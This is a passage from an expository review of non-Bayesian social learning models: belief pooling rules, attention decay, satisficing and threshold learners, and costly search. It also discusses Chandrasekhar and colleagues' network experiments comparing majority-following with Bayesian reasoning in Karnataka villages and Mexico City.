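How quickly attention can decline without preventing learning depends on how far information has to travel. Suppose that in the line of three only C's signals are informative, and that attention in round t is of the order of 1/t^α. Total attention after round r is then about 1/r^(α−1). A signal that C receives in round r has to cross two links to reach A, so its eventual weight in A's belief is of the order of 1/r^(2(α−1)). If α is greater than 1.5, the sum of these weights is finite, and A remains uncertain however many balls C draws. In general, the threshold for α is 1 + 1/δ,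 where δ is the number of steps between the two most distant people.

Between the safe rate and this threshold, people may still learn, but slowly. In a group where everyone hears everyone and α is 1.5, someone who relies on others has only ten times as much evidence after 10,000 rounds as after 100, instead of a hundred times as much.

### Curvature

Unanimity is not quite enough for rules other than averaging and multiplying. Consider the family

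score of a state = (a × own belief^k + b × one neighbour's belief^k + …)^(1/k)

with weights that add up to 1. When k is 1, this is averaging. As k approaches 0, it becomes multiplicative pooling. When k is −1, it is the harmonic rule, which takes the reciprocal of the average reciprocal. For beliefs of 50% and 99%, the harmonic rule gives 97%, which is higher than the result of either averaging or multiplying.

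Molavi and colleagues use a rule's logarithmic curvature to measure how far it departs from multiplying neighbours' beliefs. Curvature is the amount by which one neighbour's influence on a person's belief in a state weakens when another neighbour becomes surer of that state, divided by the product of the two influences. In the family above it equals k. With positive curvature, a person's belief in a state follows the neighbours who are surest of it, and with negative curvature it follows those who doubt it most. If a rule of the scoring type respects unanimity and its curvature always lies between −1 and 1, everyone learns the truth. Averaging and the harmonic rule are therefore at the two ends of the range in which learning is guaranteed.

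The supplement proves that the guarantee can fail outside this range, using a group in which everyone hears everyone and only one person has informative signals. Suppose four people give each other and themselves equal weight, and only one of them draws a ball in each round, which matches the bag with probability 5/7. The table gives the typical change per round (averaged on the logarithmic scale) in the belief the group has nearly abandoned.

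| Curvature | Belief in the wrong bag, when the group is nearly sure of the right one | Belief in the right bag, when the group is nearly sure of the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | −29% | −8% |
| −1 (harmonic) | −17% | +2.5% |
| 0 (multiplying) | −9% | +10% |
| 1 (averaging) | −2.5% | +20% |
| 3 | +9% | +41% |

With a curvature of 3, the group can never settle on the truth. When it is nearly sure of the right bag, a correct ball cuts its remaining doubt by 8%, but a misleading ball raises it by 67%. Misleading balls are less common, but not by enough to offset this. With a curvature of −3, the group can get stuck on the wrong bag, because its small remaining belief in the right one tends to shrink. The rules in between always escape from mistakes, though the harmonic rule does so slowly.

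### The speed of learning

When people combine beliefs by multiplying them, with weights that add up to 1, Molavi and colleagues give an exact long-run speed of learning. The evidence against a false state grows each round by the average strength of everyone's signals against it, weighted by their influence. The overall speed is the rate for the false state that is hardest to rule out. If people change their weights over time, a person's influence in one round also depends on the weights others use in later rounds.

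If the bag is yellow, one draw adds 3/7 of a ball on average, since 5/7 of draws are yellow and 2/7 blue. If only B in the line can draw, the group gains 3/7 × 3/7, or about 0.18 balls per round, and reaches 99.9% certainty after about 41 rounds. If only A can draw, the group gains 0.12 balls per round and needs about 62 rounds. Giving the same draws to the better-connected person makes learning 50% faster.

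The formula also implies that if all three draw, the group gains 3/7 of a ball per round, the same as each would gain alone. Bayesians who pooled their evidence would gain 9/7. Averaging log-odds lets people benefit from others' knowledge and smooths out bad luck, but people with equally good signals do not learn faster in the long run than they would alone.

### Groups that mix rules

In these results, people may change their weights, but they all use the same kind of rule. Oukaci, Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides (October 2026) proved in *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Heterogeneous and Time-Varying Aggregation Rules* that everyone still learns the truth when each person has a different rule and changes it from round to round. The rules must still respect unanimity and have curvature between −1 and 1, attention must fade more slowly than 1/t, and the network and the schedule of changes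 must be fixed in advance.

They also proved that any such rule is equivalent to multiplying with weights that depend on people's beliefs. When A is at 50% and B is at 99%, averaging the two probabilities equally gives B's log-odds a weight of 23%, while the harmonic rule gives them 77%.

Since the weights always add up to 1, nobody can gain more evidence per round, in the long run, than someone who saw only the group's strongest signal in each round. For three people drawing from the yellow bag, the limit is 0.95 balls per round. It applies to rules that average evidence, although Oukaci and colleagues describe it as a limit on any form of social interaction. Bayesians, who add their evidence instead, would gain 9/7 (about 1.29) balls per round.

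Curvature has a large effect on speed when attention fades slowly to zero. With negative curvature throughout the group, everyone rules out each false state at least as fast as the member best able to do so alone. With positive curvature, nobody is faster than the member least able to do so alone. Under averaging, if someone with a quarter of the weight still gives the wrong bag 1%, a listener's score for that bag can't fall below 0.25%. Under the harmonic rule, if that person gives the wrong bag one chance in a million, a listener's score is at most four in a million. A single member without useful signals can therefore hold back a group that averages, but not one that uses the harmonic rule.

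Oukaci and colleagues illustrated this with a simulated six-person committee assessing a project. Two engineers can detect technical problems, two economists can detect excessive costs, and two managers have weak evidence about both. When all the members switched to the harmonic rule in the tenth round, their doubts vanished faster than when they kept their earlier rules. This fits the theory, in which a group that multiplies beliefs rules out a technical problem at the committee's average speed, about a third of the engineers' speed.

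Oukaci and colleagues conjecture that any network should use the harmonic rule with fading attention. Their simulated members start undecided, report honestly and understand their signals, the conditions that suit the rule best. Under the harmonic rule, anyone who nearly rules out the truth has something close to a veto. As the table above shows, a group that is nearly sure of the wrong bag recovers about eight times more slowly under this rule than under averaging. Oukaci and colleagues accept that deferring to one member could amplify that member's errors if they are misinformed or manipulative.

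### A wider family of averaging rules

*Dynamic Opinion Aggregation* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Corrao and Lanzani, 2022) derives rules from a goal instead of from consistency requirements. In each round, a person chooses the estimate that minimizes a penalty for disagreeing with the neighbours' last estimates. If three estimates of a well's depth are 10, 14 and 30 metres and the penalty is the squared distance, the best choice is the average, 18. If the penalty is the plain distance, the best choice is the median, 14, which doesn't depend on how extreme the 30 is.

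They proved that penalties of this kind produce exactly the rules with three properties: people who all agree keep their estimates, a rise in others' estimates never lowers one's own, and if everyone's estimate rises by the same amount, the new estimate rises by that amount too. The penalty must be lowest when a person matches neighbours who agree with each other, and each further step away must add more to the penalty than the last. DeGroot's rule is one of these rules, and so is multiplying with weights that add up to 1, if people measure their opinions in log-odds.

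Some members of the family violate the monotonicity axiom of Molavi and colleagues, because people may ignore a neighbour whose opinion is far from the others. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues therefore distinguish strong ties, through which a neighbour always has some effect, from weak ties, which matter only for some combinations of opinions. Under averaging, all ties are strong. People are guaranteed to reach consensus if strong ties connect everyone and at least one person always gives some weight to their own last opinion, but weak ties do not guarantee it. In one of their examples, four people take weighted medians and start at 0, 0.5, 1 and 1. The first moves to 0.5 and then nobody moves again, although averaging with the same weights would bring all four to the same opinion.

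Large crowds can also go wrong if people mind being too low more than being too high, because high estimates then influence them more than low ones. In one version of this rule, where each measurement is equally likely to be one metre too high or too low, the crowd settles 0.43 metres too high however many people join. Under averaging, the errors would cancel out in a large crowd as long as no one kept too much influence.

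In this work, people get one signal each and can reach the truth only if the crowd grows, so it answers a different question from Molavi and colleagues' work. Its foundation explains why people might take a median instead of an average, but not why they treat their neighbours' revised estimates as new data in every round.

### What the guarantees depend on

None of these theorems derives forgetting from the effort of remembering. They assume imperfect recall, and the informal justification is that Bayesian inference is hard. In the line of three, A needs to remember only two old numbers to avoid double counting, and few people would find that difficult. A theory closer to Simon's procedural rationality would explain when remembering is worth the effort, and might predict that people forget in large networks but not in small ones. The axioms also don't explain why the weights should add up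 to 1, the condition that matters most for learning.

The model also assumes that people process private signals perfectly. Molavi and colleagues point out that if they don't, the multiplication formula still holds but the guarantee of learning may fail. Suppose the bag is yellow and everyone treats a blue ball as three times as strong evidence as a yellow one. An average draw then adds 5/7 − 3 × 2/7, or −1/7 of a ball, to the evidence for yellow, and the group grows more and more certain of the wrong bag.

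Neighbours must also observe each other's exact beliefs, or actions that fully reveal them. When people persistently mishear each other, averaged opinions drift unless someone keeps some weight on their own first opinion. Banerjee and Compte proved that one such person can stop the drift for everyone in a connected group, though in the long run only the first opinions of people who do this influence the group.

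That remedy conflicts with unanimity. Suppose people multiply with weights that total 1 and give a tenth of the weight to their first opinion, which stays the same while the evidence grows. If the bag is yellow, someone who started undecided would typically level off at a little over four balls, or a belief of about 98%, and never become certain. That would be good enough for most purposes, but it counts as a failure in the theorems, where learning means becoming certain in the end.

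Finally, evidence must keep arriving, because a group that follows a unanimous rule cannot correct its early mistakes by talking alone.

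## Models in which people stop at a good-enough answer

The theorems on averaging and multiplying assume that people keep listening forever, and in several of them a group succeeds only if its members become certain. Satisficers in Simon's strict sense stop searching as soon as a result meets their standard. In social learning, they may search through other people's opinions or options that others have already tried.

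### Asking until sure enough

Suppose someone draws a ball from one of the two bags, then asks other people one at a time what colour they drew. Each ball matches the bag with probability 5/7, independently of the others. The person applies Bayes's rule and stops asking once either bag has a probability of at least 0.85. A single ball gives a probability of 0.714. Two yellow balls, or three yellow and one blue, give 25/29, or 0.862, so the person stops as soon as one colour is two ahead.

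Grouping the signals in pairs shows how long this takes. Both balls in a pair match the bag with probability 25/49, and both mislead with probability 4/49. Otherwise they cancel out and the person is back at even odds. Each pair therefore ends the search with probability 29/49, so the search takes 49/29 pairs on average, or about 3.4 signals, counting the person's own. The answer is wrong in 4 out of 29 searches, or about 14%.

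Someone who always collected five signals and followed the majority would be wrong slightly more often, 14.5% of the time. The stopping rule does as well with a third fewer signals because it saves questions when the early evidence agrees. Other standards give other bargains:

| Lead at which the person stops | Belief on stopping | Average number of signals | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 1 | 29% |
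| 2 | 86% | 3.4 | 14% |
| 3 | 94% | 6.2 | 6% |
| 4 | 97.5% | 8.9 | 2.5% |

Since evidence comes in whole balls, a person who wants to be 75% sure behaves exactly like one who wants to be 85% sure.

### Sources who repeat one another

Now suppose that every source repeats the colour that one person, H, drew, and that the asker doesn't know this. The asker then always adopts H's answer. If the asker's own ball matches H's, the first source completes a lead of two and the search ends. If it doesn't, the first source brings the asker back to even odds, and the next two create a lead of two for H's colour. H's answer is wrong 29% of the time, twice as often as the asker's belief of 86% implies. The search is also shorter, at 2.8 signals on average, so the asker has no reason to suspect a problem. A higher standard doesn't help, because enough repetitions will meet any standard.

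Partial repetition causes fewer errors. If each source after the first has a 50% chance of copying the previous answer and otherwise reports their own ball, the asker is wrong 21% of the time.

When the same few people keep talking to each other, stopping can limit their overconfidence. In the line of three, where A and B drew yellow and C drew blue, people who multiply beliefs with full weights become ever more certain. If each instead stops listening on reaching 85% but keeps reporting their belief, A stops after one round with a lead of two balls, B after two rounds with three, and C after three rounds with four. Their beliefs of 86%, 94% and 97.5% are too high, since the evidence justifies only 71%, but they rise no further. C listens longest and ends up the most certain of yellow, despite having drawn blue.

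### Switching only with enough support

People can also require an opinion to have enough support among their neighbours before adopting it. In *Threshold learning dynamics in social networks*, González-Avella, Eguíluz and colleagues (2018) modelled people who choose between two actions, one of which is better. Everyone starts by following one private signal. At each later step, one randomly chosen person gets a new signal. If it favours the other action, they switch only if the share of their neighbours already taking that action exceeds a threshold. People remember only their current action.

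Suppose that a very large group, in which everyone sees everyone, guesses the colour of the yellow bag. At the start about 71% say "yellow". If the threshold is 50%, people who say "blue" and then draw a yellow ball find enough support and switch. People who say "yellow" and draw a blue ball find only 29% support for blue, so they stay. The share saying "yellow" therefore grows until everybody is right. If the threshold is 20%, both kinds of switch have enough support, so people keep changing their minds for ever and the share saying "yellow" stays near 71%. If the threshold is 80%, neither kind has enough support, and everyone keeps their first guess.

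González-Avella and colleagues proved that such a group learns if and only if the threshold lies between 1 − p and p, where p is the probability that a signal is right. A threshold of one half therefore works whenever signals are better than chance, but poor signals leave little room for other thresholds. If signals are right 60% of the time, for example, the threshold must lie between 40% and 60%. In a finite group, the constant switching eventually stops by chance, but the average wait grows exponentially with group size.

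In these models, a crowd can fail to use its information even though everyone has the same influence, whereas under averaging a large crowd goes wrong because someone keeps too much influence.

In simulations with 10,000 people, González-Avella and colleagues found that groups learned over a wider range of thresholds when people had eight neighbours on average than when everyone saw everyone. With signals that are right 60% of the time and a threshold of 30%, a fully connected group keeps switching indefinitely. On a grid where each person sees the nearest 56 others, the group settles on the right action, but with 828 neighbours it does not. Small neighbourhoods differ from each other by chance, so some people who are right have few neighbours who are wrong, and misleading signals can't make them switch. The right action then spreads outwards from these clusters.

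In the simulations, everyone has the same threshold, and González-Avella and colleagues left open what happens when thresholds differ between people. Experimenters have measured a similar threshold in people learning conventions, so modellers could base its size on data instead of choosing it freely.

### Paying to look at another option

Threshold learners receive their signals without having to search for them. In models of costly search, people see what others have chosen and then decide how much to find out for themselves.

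In *Collective Search in Networks* (Lomys 2023), people choose one after another between two options of unknown quality. Each person sees some earlier choices, inspects one option for free, and can pay to inspect the other before taking the better one. Inspection reveals an option's exact quality, but nobody sees what others inspected.

Suppose that qualities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and a person finds an option worth 70. The other option is better with probability 30%, by 15 on average, so inspecting it is worth 4.5. But if earlier people chose the first option, one of them may have inspected both and kept the better. If the chance of that is one half, inspecting the other option is worth only 2.25. With a search cost of 3, someone on their own would stop at any quality above about 75, while someone who always put that chance at one half would stop at any quality above about 65. Watching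 others thus lowers the quality at which it makes sense to stop.

Stopping at a good-enough answer can leave a group stuck on the worse option. The more people choose an option, the likelier it seems that somebody has compared it with the alternative, so each newcomer has less reason to check. Mueller-Frank and Pai proved in *Social Learning with Costly Search* (2016) that, when everyone sees all earlier choices, people eventually choose the better option with near certainty if and only if search costs can be arbitrarily close to zero. Otherwise, people can stop checking while the group is still wrong.

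Lomys uses a more modest benchmark, the success rate of a person who has the lowest possible search cost and nobody to observe. If every search cost exceeds some positive minimum, groups fall short of this benchmark when everyone sees everyone else or when each person sees at most one other. They can reach it in some networks with infinitely many people who see nobody, even if the share of such people shrinks to zero. These isolated people choose independently, so someone who sees enough of their choices can tell which option to inspect first.

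Links can do harm in other models too. In *Learning Dynamics in Social Networks* (2021), Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn found that people learn more about a new product when listening runs one way than when it is mutual or their contacts form cliques. In an earlier version, *An Inspection Model of Learning in Networks*, one direct link is better than an infinite chain of indirect links. In their *Experimentation in Networks* (2024), people experiment and learn from their neighbours' successes. In denser networks, people experiment less and the group produces less information in total. People are best off at an intermediate density.

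Observers' inferences also depend on which details of a choice they can see. In Garcia and Shelegia's *Consumer search with observational learning*, shoppers see what one earlier shopper bought, then visit firms until they find a product that suits them well enough. Shoppers do not see the price the earlier shopper paid or whether that shopper visited any other firm, so they cannot tell a purchase made after ten visits from one made after a single visit.

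*Network and Timing Effects in Social Learning* (Hann-Caruthers, Pan and Tamuz, 2024) studies people deciding when to take a costly action that they cannot undo. They can delay it to learn from their neighbours. In networks shaped like a line, even patient people do not converge on the best action.

### Keeping, exploring or copying

Simon's satisficer adjusts its aspiration level to experience, which in a group can include how well others are doing. Guida, Mittone and Morreale (2024), in *Innovative search and imitation heuristics*, simulated 20, 50 or 80 agents choosing among 100 options with average payoffs between 55 and 95. Agents try an option for ten periods and compare the average result with their aspiration. Those who do worse than the group aspire to the group's average. The others aspire to their own past result, raised by 5% half the time.

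Satisfied agents keep their option. Dissatisfied explorers pick a random option that nobody is using. Dissatisfied imitators copy the most popular option if they are performing below the group's average, and otherwise copy one of the top 5% of performers. An option's payoff falls by 1% for each other agent using it, and agents whose average result is 60 or less are replaced by new ones.

Imitators did better than explorers on average and dropped out less often, so they came to outnumber explorers even in some groups where they started as a minority. They used the options that explorers had found, but bore nearly all the losses from crowding, and their results declined over time. Explorers did worst among many other explorers, since fewer options were free.

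These results depend on how Guida and colleagues define satisfaction. An agent that aspires to 5% more than its current result can never be satisfied with it, so a coin toss decides whether an above-average agent searches. The crowding cost also makes this a different problem from learning a fact, because a fact stays true however many people believe it. Game theorists have found aspiration rules that lead players to efficient outcomes. However, according to *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025), research on such rules had not dealt with noisy payoffs, which people usually get when they try something.

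### Whether satisficing is optimal search

In models such as that of Lomys, people stop at a good-enough option because it is the best policy for someone who must pay to search. On this view, satisficing is a form of optimization. Dean, in *Bounded Rationality Lecture 1*, gives the derivation for someone who inspects options one by one at a fixed cost and can return to any of them. The best policy is to stop at the first option above a cutoff that satisfies

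search cost = expected value of max(quality of the next option − cutoff, 0)

If one option remains, inspecting it is worthwhile only when the best found so far is below the cutoff. If two remain and the best so far is below the cutoff, inspecting one more is worthwhile. If the best so far is above the cutoff, another inspection isn't worthwhile now and won't be later, because the best so far never falls. The same reasoning extends to any number of options. The cutoff falls as the search cost rises, rises when options vary more, and does not depend on the number of options.

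Simon knew of this equivalence, because he had derived the optimal acceptance price for his house seller, but he objected to the knowledge that optimizing requires. He wrote in 1955 that the organism "does not in general know these costs". A seller needs almost no information to use an acceptance price, but Simon pointed out that setting the best one takes "virtually complete information" about future offers. In his Nobel lecture, he made the same complaint about the economist George Stigler's 1961 theory of search, in which the searcher balances the cost of looking further against the return. He conceded that aspirations that adapt to experience might, in the long run, lead to the same choices as optimal search.

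Bendor, Kumar and Siegel show in *Satisficing: A 'Pretty Good' Heuristic* that, in their model, satisficing can produce optimal behaviour in the long run for one class of problems, and sensible but not optimal behaviour for the rest.

In the two-bag example, if a right answer is worth $100 and each source costs the same to consult, stopping at a lead of two is the best policy for any cost between about $2.80 and $6.20. The asker therefore needs only a rough idea of the cost, which counts in favour of the optimizers. But the calculation assumes that the sources are independent. If the asker knew that they all repeat H, the best policy would be to ask nobody, however low the cost. H's ball either agrees with the asker's own or leaves even odds, so hearing about it never makes the guess more accurate. To set the right standard, the asker must know where the sources got their opinions, and people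 seldom know that.

People don't always optimize even when they can. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Rosenfeld and Kraus had students write programs for two decision problems. The students' grades depended on performance and they could use unlimited computing power, yet none of the 98 programs calculated the exact optimum. Judges found that about three quarters of the programs addressed goals in order of urgency, stopped at satisfactory values and relaxed those values when necessary. A few used a round cutoff such as 800 where the best was 789.20, which could reflect either satisficing or careless optimizing.

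Simon's approach also has a gap. The same paper quotes Reinhard Selten, an economist who formalized how aspirations adapt, as admitting that the theory does not explain where the first aspiration level comes from. The starting level can matter because, in the model of *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026), an agent whose standard is out of reach never settles on anything.

### Known risks and unknown ones

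Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, argue that the two sides describe different situations. Under what they call risk, a person knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, so an optimal policy exists and satisficing can at best match it. For example, someone who wants the best of a randomly ordered series of candidates, and can't go back, should pass over the first 37% and then take the first candidate who is better than all of them. Under uncertainty, people do not know everything that could happen, and under intractability they know but cannot compute the best choice. In both cases, researchers have no optimal policy to use as a benchmark and can only test strategies against each other.

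Artinger and colleagues explain why a simple rule can do best in such tests. A model's prediction error comes partly from oversimplifying (bias) and partly from estimating its parameters from limited data (variance). A simple rule has more bias but less variance. They cite a comparison on 63 data sets in which simple rules did well when data were scarce but lost their advantage as the data grew.

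Someone with ten sources would have to judge 45 pairs to estimate how much they copy each other. If that person has little experience of the sources, a plain count might do better than a correction based on bad estimates. This is a conjecture, since the comparisons in the review concern matters such as customers' purchases and investments. In the earlier example, the plain count was wrong twice as often as the asker believed, so the bias can also be large.

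Nearly all the online used-car dealers in one study followed an aspiration rule, starting with a high price and cutting it at fixed intervals until the car sold. An equilibrium model of optimizing sellers matched the average price and the spread of prices, but only the aspiration rule predicted how prices changed over time. The rule also explained why two nearly identical cars at the same dealer can have different prices, since one has been for sale longer and has been marked down further.

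### Whether the models can be wrong

A model may be able to explain anything if the modeller can freely choose people's aspirations. Bendor, Diermeier and Ting (2002), in *The Empirical Content of Adaptive Models*, proved that any outcome can be stable in games where players keep what satisfies them and otherwise search. Suppose two farmers earn 10 from an old seed and could earn 20 from a new one. If their aspirations start at 8, the old seed satisfies them and they never try the new one. This remains true if aspirations adjust to experience, because they rise to 10, which the old seed still meets. If their aspirations started at 15, both farmers would search. A modeller who picks the starting aspirations after seeing the result can therefore explain either one.

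Bendor and colleagues suggest two ways to narrow the outcomes that satisficing models predict. If people's behaviour sometimes changes at random, the long-run pattern no longer depends on where they started. If people's aspirations also depend on what their peers earn, far fewer outcomes are stable, since someone earning 10 may become dissatisfied after seeing one neighbour earn 20. Satisficing is therefore better tested in social learning than in solitary choice, provided that researchers know whom each person can see.

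Choices alone reveal little about whether people satisfice. Dean notes that if the order of search is fixed, satisficing predicts only that choices are consistent, as optimization does. If the order can vary and nobody records it, any set of choices fits. *Satisficing Equilibrium* (2024) cites a proof that choices cannot distinguish picking one of one's few best options from many other models of bounded rationality. Lomys and Tarantino show in *Identification in Search Models with Social Information* that researchers will also misestimate search costs if they ignore what people learned from their peers, and that the direction of the error depends on the data. For example, a shopper may stop early because of high search costs or because she watched a friend search.

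Dean's solution is to record the search as well as the final choice. If people always hold the best option found so far, each switch should be to a better option, and the search should end at the first option above the standard. The record could also distinguish Simon's satisficer from an optimal searcher. If two people have the same search costs and the same knowledge of what is on offer, but one happens to see several poor options first, that person's standard falls if they are a satisficer and stays the same if they are an optimal searcher.

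For learning from others, researchers would also need to know whom people asked, in what order, and what those sources had heard. The rule for the bags would then predict that people stop at a lead of two, whether it took one source or eleven, whereas someone who had decided in advance to ask five sources would stop at five whatever the lead. Estimating each person's aspiration level from some searches and using it to predict the rest would keep the modeller from choosing that level after seeing the results.

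## Laboratory networks that test averaging against Bayesian reasoning

Researchers can tell someone who averages from a Bayesian only when the two would act differently and the researchers know what each person has heard. Everyday conversation seldom meets either condition. Chandrasekhar and colleagues met both in their experiment with two bags of coloured balls, which they ran in villages in Karnataka, India, and at a university in Mexico City. Players could tell each other only which bag they thought more likely.

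### The majority rule and clans

When people exchange guesses instead of exact beliefs, the averaging rule becomes the majority rule. In each round, people adopt the most common guess among their own last guess and those of their neighbours, and keep their own if there is a tie.

In the line of three, A and B start by saying "yellow" and C says "blue". Under the majority rule, nobody ever changes their guess. A sees only yellow guesses, B sees two yellow and one blue, and C sees one of each and stays with blue. A Bayesian C would infer from B's second "yellow" that A had a yellow ball, and would switch.

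C gets stuck because of a tie, but larger groups can get stuck without one. Chandrasekhar and colleagues call a group a clan if it has at least two members and each member has at least as many links inside the group as outside it. Suppose every member of a clan says "blue" in some round. A member with three links inside and three outside then counts at least four blues, including their own, against at most three yellows, and says "blue" again. Every other member also counts more blues than yellows, because their own guess breaks any tie between insiders and outsiders. The clan therefore says "blue" in every later round, even if everybody outside it says "yellow".

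The trap disappears if people can report exact beliefs. Suppose three friends all drew blue balls from the yellow bag, so their belief in yellow starts at 2/7. Each also has two outside contacts whose belief in yellow stays at 5/7. If the friends average, their belief in yellow rises to 46% after one round and 56% after two, so they now favor yellow. Under the majority rule, each friend counts three blue guesses, including their own, and two yellow ones in every round, and so keeps guessing blue. Averaging lets small differences in an outsider's confidence affect the friends' beliefs, whereas a guess shows a change in confidence only when the change is large enough to flip it.

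Chandrasekhar and colleagues proved that this difference persists in very large networks where the number of contacts per person is capped. If people average exact beliefs, everyone ends up guessing correctly. The same is true of Bayesians who exchange only guesses, as long as everyone knows that everyone is a Bayesian. But if a fixed share of people follow the majority rule and a fixed share live in clans of limited size, some people stay wrong forever, however large the network becomes. Among separate clans of three, all three members draw the wrong ball in 2.3% of cases. If half the population are majority-followers, the chance that a clan consists of three majority-followers with wrong balls is 0.3%. These are minimum rates, since a clan can also agree on the wrong colour later. Rounding reported beliefs, for example to the nearest tenth, does not remove the problem entirely, though the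 clans that get stuck must then meet a stricter definition.

Such clans are likely wherever friends of friends tend to be friends. In a model where people link to others nearby with some fixed probability and to distant people only rarely, the share of people in small local clans stays above zero as the population grows. If people instead form a few links at random, that share falls toward zero.

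### The experiment in Karnataka and Mexico City

Chandrasekhar and colleagues ran 95 sessions with 665 people in 19 Karnataka villages in 2011, and 50 sessions with 350 undergraduates in Mexico City in 2017. Each group of seven played on three networks, in random order and in random positions. The researchers chose the networks so that Bayesians and majority-followers would disagree as often as possible.

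Each player saw a drawing of the whole network with their own place marked, and was told the colour of one ball, which indicated the correct bag with probability 5/7. Players got no further draws. All seven then guessed the bag simultaneously. Before every later guess, they received a sheet with their neighbours' latest guesses coloured in, and they kept the earlier sheets. The game ended at random after one of the rounds, and lasted six rounds on average.

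The researchers paid participants for one randomly chosen round. A correct guess in that round earned a villager 100 rupees on top of 20 for taking part, which together came to just under a day's wage. Students could earn 100 pesos on top of 50, slightly more than a research assistant's hourly pay.

In the line of three, a Bayesian A should repeat B's previous guess from the third round on. A Bayesian B should settle on an answer in the second round and ignore A's and C's later guesses. Majority-followers treat every guess as equally informative in every round.

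The table gives the share of cases in which players behaved in a way that Bayesians would not, with the number of cases in brackets. A group of Bayesians who made no mistakes and trusted each other to be Bayesians would score zero on every line.

| Behaviour | Villagers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| A clan stayed with a wrong guess that Bayesians would have left | 94.6% (74) | 30.3% (33) |
| A player failed to copy a neighbour who saw everything the player saw and more | 82.9% (140) | 54.5% (112) |
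| A player who could already tell which colour most people had drawn changed their guess, as the majority rule would | 94.5% (73) | 60.0% (35) |
| A player responded to a neighbour who could not have learned anything new | 93.1% (159) | 61.4% (57) |

The villagers behaved almost exactly as majority-followers would. The students were somewhere between majority-following and Bayesian reasoning, and some of their figures are imprecise. The 30.3% for clans, for example, has a standard error of 14 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a few per cent to nearly 60%.

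The last two lines are the stronger evidence against Bayesian reasoning. A Bayesian who suspects that the neighbours are majority-followers has reason to hesitate before copying one of them, so a clan containing such people may stay wrong for good reasons. But somebody who knows which colour most of the seven drew has nothing more to learn, whatever the others are like. Even a Bayesian will sometimes make mistakes, so zero is too strict a standard, but it would take a great many mistakes to reach 60%.

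Agranov, Gillen and Persitz corrected the prediction about copying in *A Comment on "Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks"* (2024). Chandrasekhar and colleagues had stated that a Bayesian should copy any neighbour who sees everything the Bayesian sees and more. In one counterexample, signals are right 70% of the time and P hears Q, R and S. R hears P, Q, S and one other person, so by the original statement P should copy R. S hears P, R and four strangers. P, Q and R draw blue and S draws yellow. When S guesses "yellow" a second time despite hearing two blues, P can tell that at least three of the four strangers drew yellow, which makes yellow 59% likely. P should therefore not copy R's second guess, "blue", which R made before hearing S's second guess. Copying is safe only if the better-informed neighbour also sees everything that the person's other neighbours see. The correction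 affects one position in one of the three experimental networks, and Agranov and colleagues report that it changes none of the results.

### How many players were Bayesians

Chandrasekhar and colleagues also fitted a model in which each player is either a Bayesian or a majority-follower. All players make random mistakes at the same rate. The Bayesians know the proportion of each type and account for it, but they don't account for the mistakes.

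The second round shows how often people made mistakes, because both Bayesian and averaging participants should then follow the majority of the first guesses they can see. Villagers departed from that majority 12.9% of the time and students 13.4%. The two groups were about equally careful when the task needed only counting, which suggests that the students' advantage came from the harder reasoning of later rounds.

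The estimated share of Bayesians is 10% among the villagers, with a standard error of 13 points, and 50% among the students, with a standard error of 18. The villagers' share could be anywhere from zero to a third. The gap between the samples is a little under twice its standard error, so these estimates alone leave some doubt about whether the groups differ. The samples differ much more clearly in their rates of stuck clans.

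A second version of the estimate predicts each player's next guess from what that player has actually seen, and gives 10% and 40%. It uses only the first three rounds because, by the fourth, at least one player in 58% of the sessions had seen guesses that a Bayesian who expected no mistakes would have thought impossible.

### Simulated conversations in 75 villages

An experiment with seven players on a network chosen to be difficult cannot show how often people get stuck in ordinary life. To get some idea, Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020), in *Supplement to "Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks"*, simulated the majority rule on the real networks of 75 Karnataka villages, using the links through which households pass on information. Each household received one signal, right 60% of the time, and then followed the majority for 200 rounds. The researchers ran the simulation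 200 times for each village.

On average, 20% to 25% of households got stuck on the wrong answer, and in the worst village more than 45% did. Since 40% of households start out wrong, conversation helped in the average village, but much less than pooling the whole village's signals, which would almost always give the right answer. About 30% of households that started with a wrong signal stayed wrong, so roughly one household in ten must have started out right and switched to the wrong answer. Villages whose networks had fewer links between groups did worse.

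The networks are real but the behaviour is assumed, and the results depend a good deal on the assumption that everyone follows the majority exactly. Suppose the three friends who are stuck on blue each have two outside contacts who say "yellow", and one friend says "yellow" by mistake. The other two now see three yellows against two blues and switch, so one mistake changes the whole clan. If real households make random mistakes 13% of the time, many stuck clans would eventually switch.

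Chandrasekhar and colleagues suggest that poor communities may be especially prone to poor learning. Villagers without access to banks often rely on tight groups of friends who lend to each other, and such groups are clans. If people also get their information from these friends, a village could learn poorly even though its members are well insured. The researchers propose village meetings, or other ways to get groups talking to each other, alongside information campaigns. Their experiment assigned people to networks and did not test either remedy.

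Tight groups that overlap in single people form what Li and Tan call social quilts, networks on which locally Bayesian people who report their beliefs always learn correctly. The same network can leave other kinds of learners stuck on wrong beliefs, so a researcher who knows the network still has to find out how people reason.

### Other explanations for the results

The four comparisons show that most villagers were not Bayesians, but a person can depart from Bayes's rule without averaging. Someone who never changes their mind would also stay stuck in a clan and fail to copy a better-informed neighbour. But stubbornness cannot explain the third line of the table, which counts people who did change their guess. For the villagers, the majority rule explains all four lines together better than simple stubbornness does.

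The experiment cannot distinguish averaging from multiplicative pooling. A listener who multiplies beliefs, treating each guess as worth one ball, in effect adds up the balls and chooses the colour with the most guesses. A listener who averages the guesses chooses the same colour. The two rules can give different answers when people report how sure they are, but Chandrasekhar and colleagues' players could not do this.

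The researchers also gave players written records, to test reasoning rather than memory. The villagers could look up every earlier guess, which removes the usual justification for assuming imperfect recall, but they still behaved as if only the last round mattered. People can therefore follow the majority rule without forgetting, and the likelier cause is difficulty in using old guesses. The experiment doesn't show how much worse people do when they also forget, or when they don't know the network, as in most conversations outside a laboratory.

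We cannot attribute the gap between the two samples to education alone, because they differed in more than schooling. The students, who had much more schooling, volunteered by email, while the researchers recruited villagers from randomly chosen households. Each villager sat at a separate station with a staff member watching, while the students shared a large classroom with two staff members. The experiments also took place six years apart, and the villagers played for more money relative to local wages. If money alone made people reason harder, the villagers should have looked more Bayesian than the students.

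### Networks of three, four and seven people

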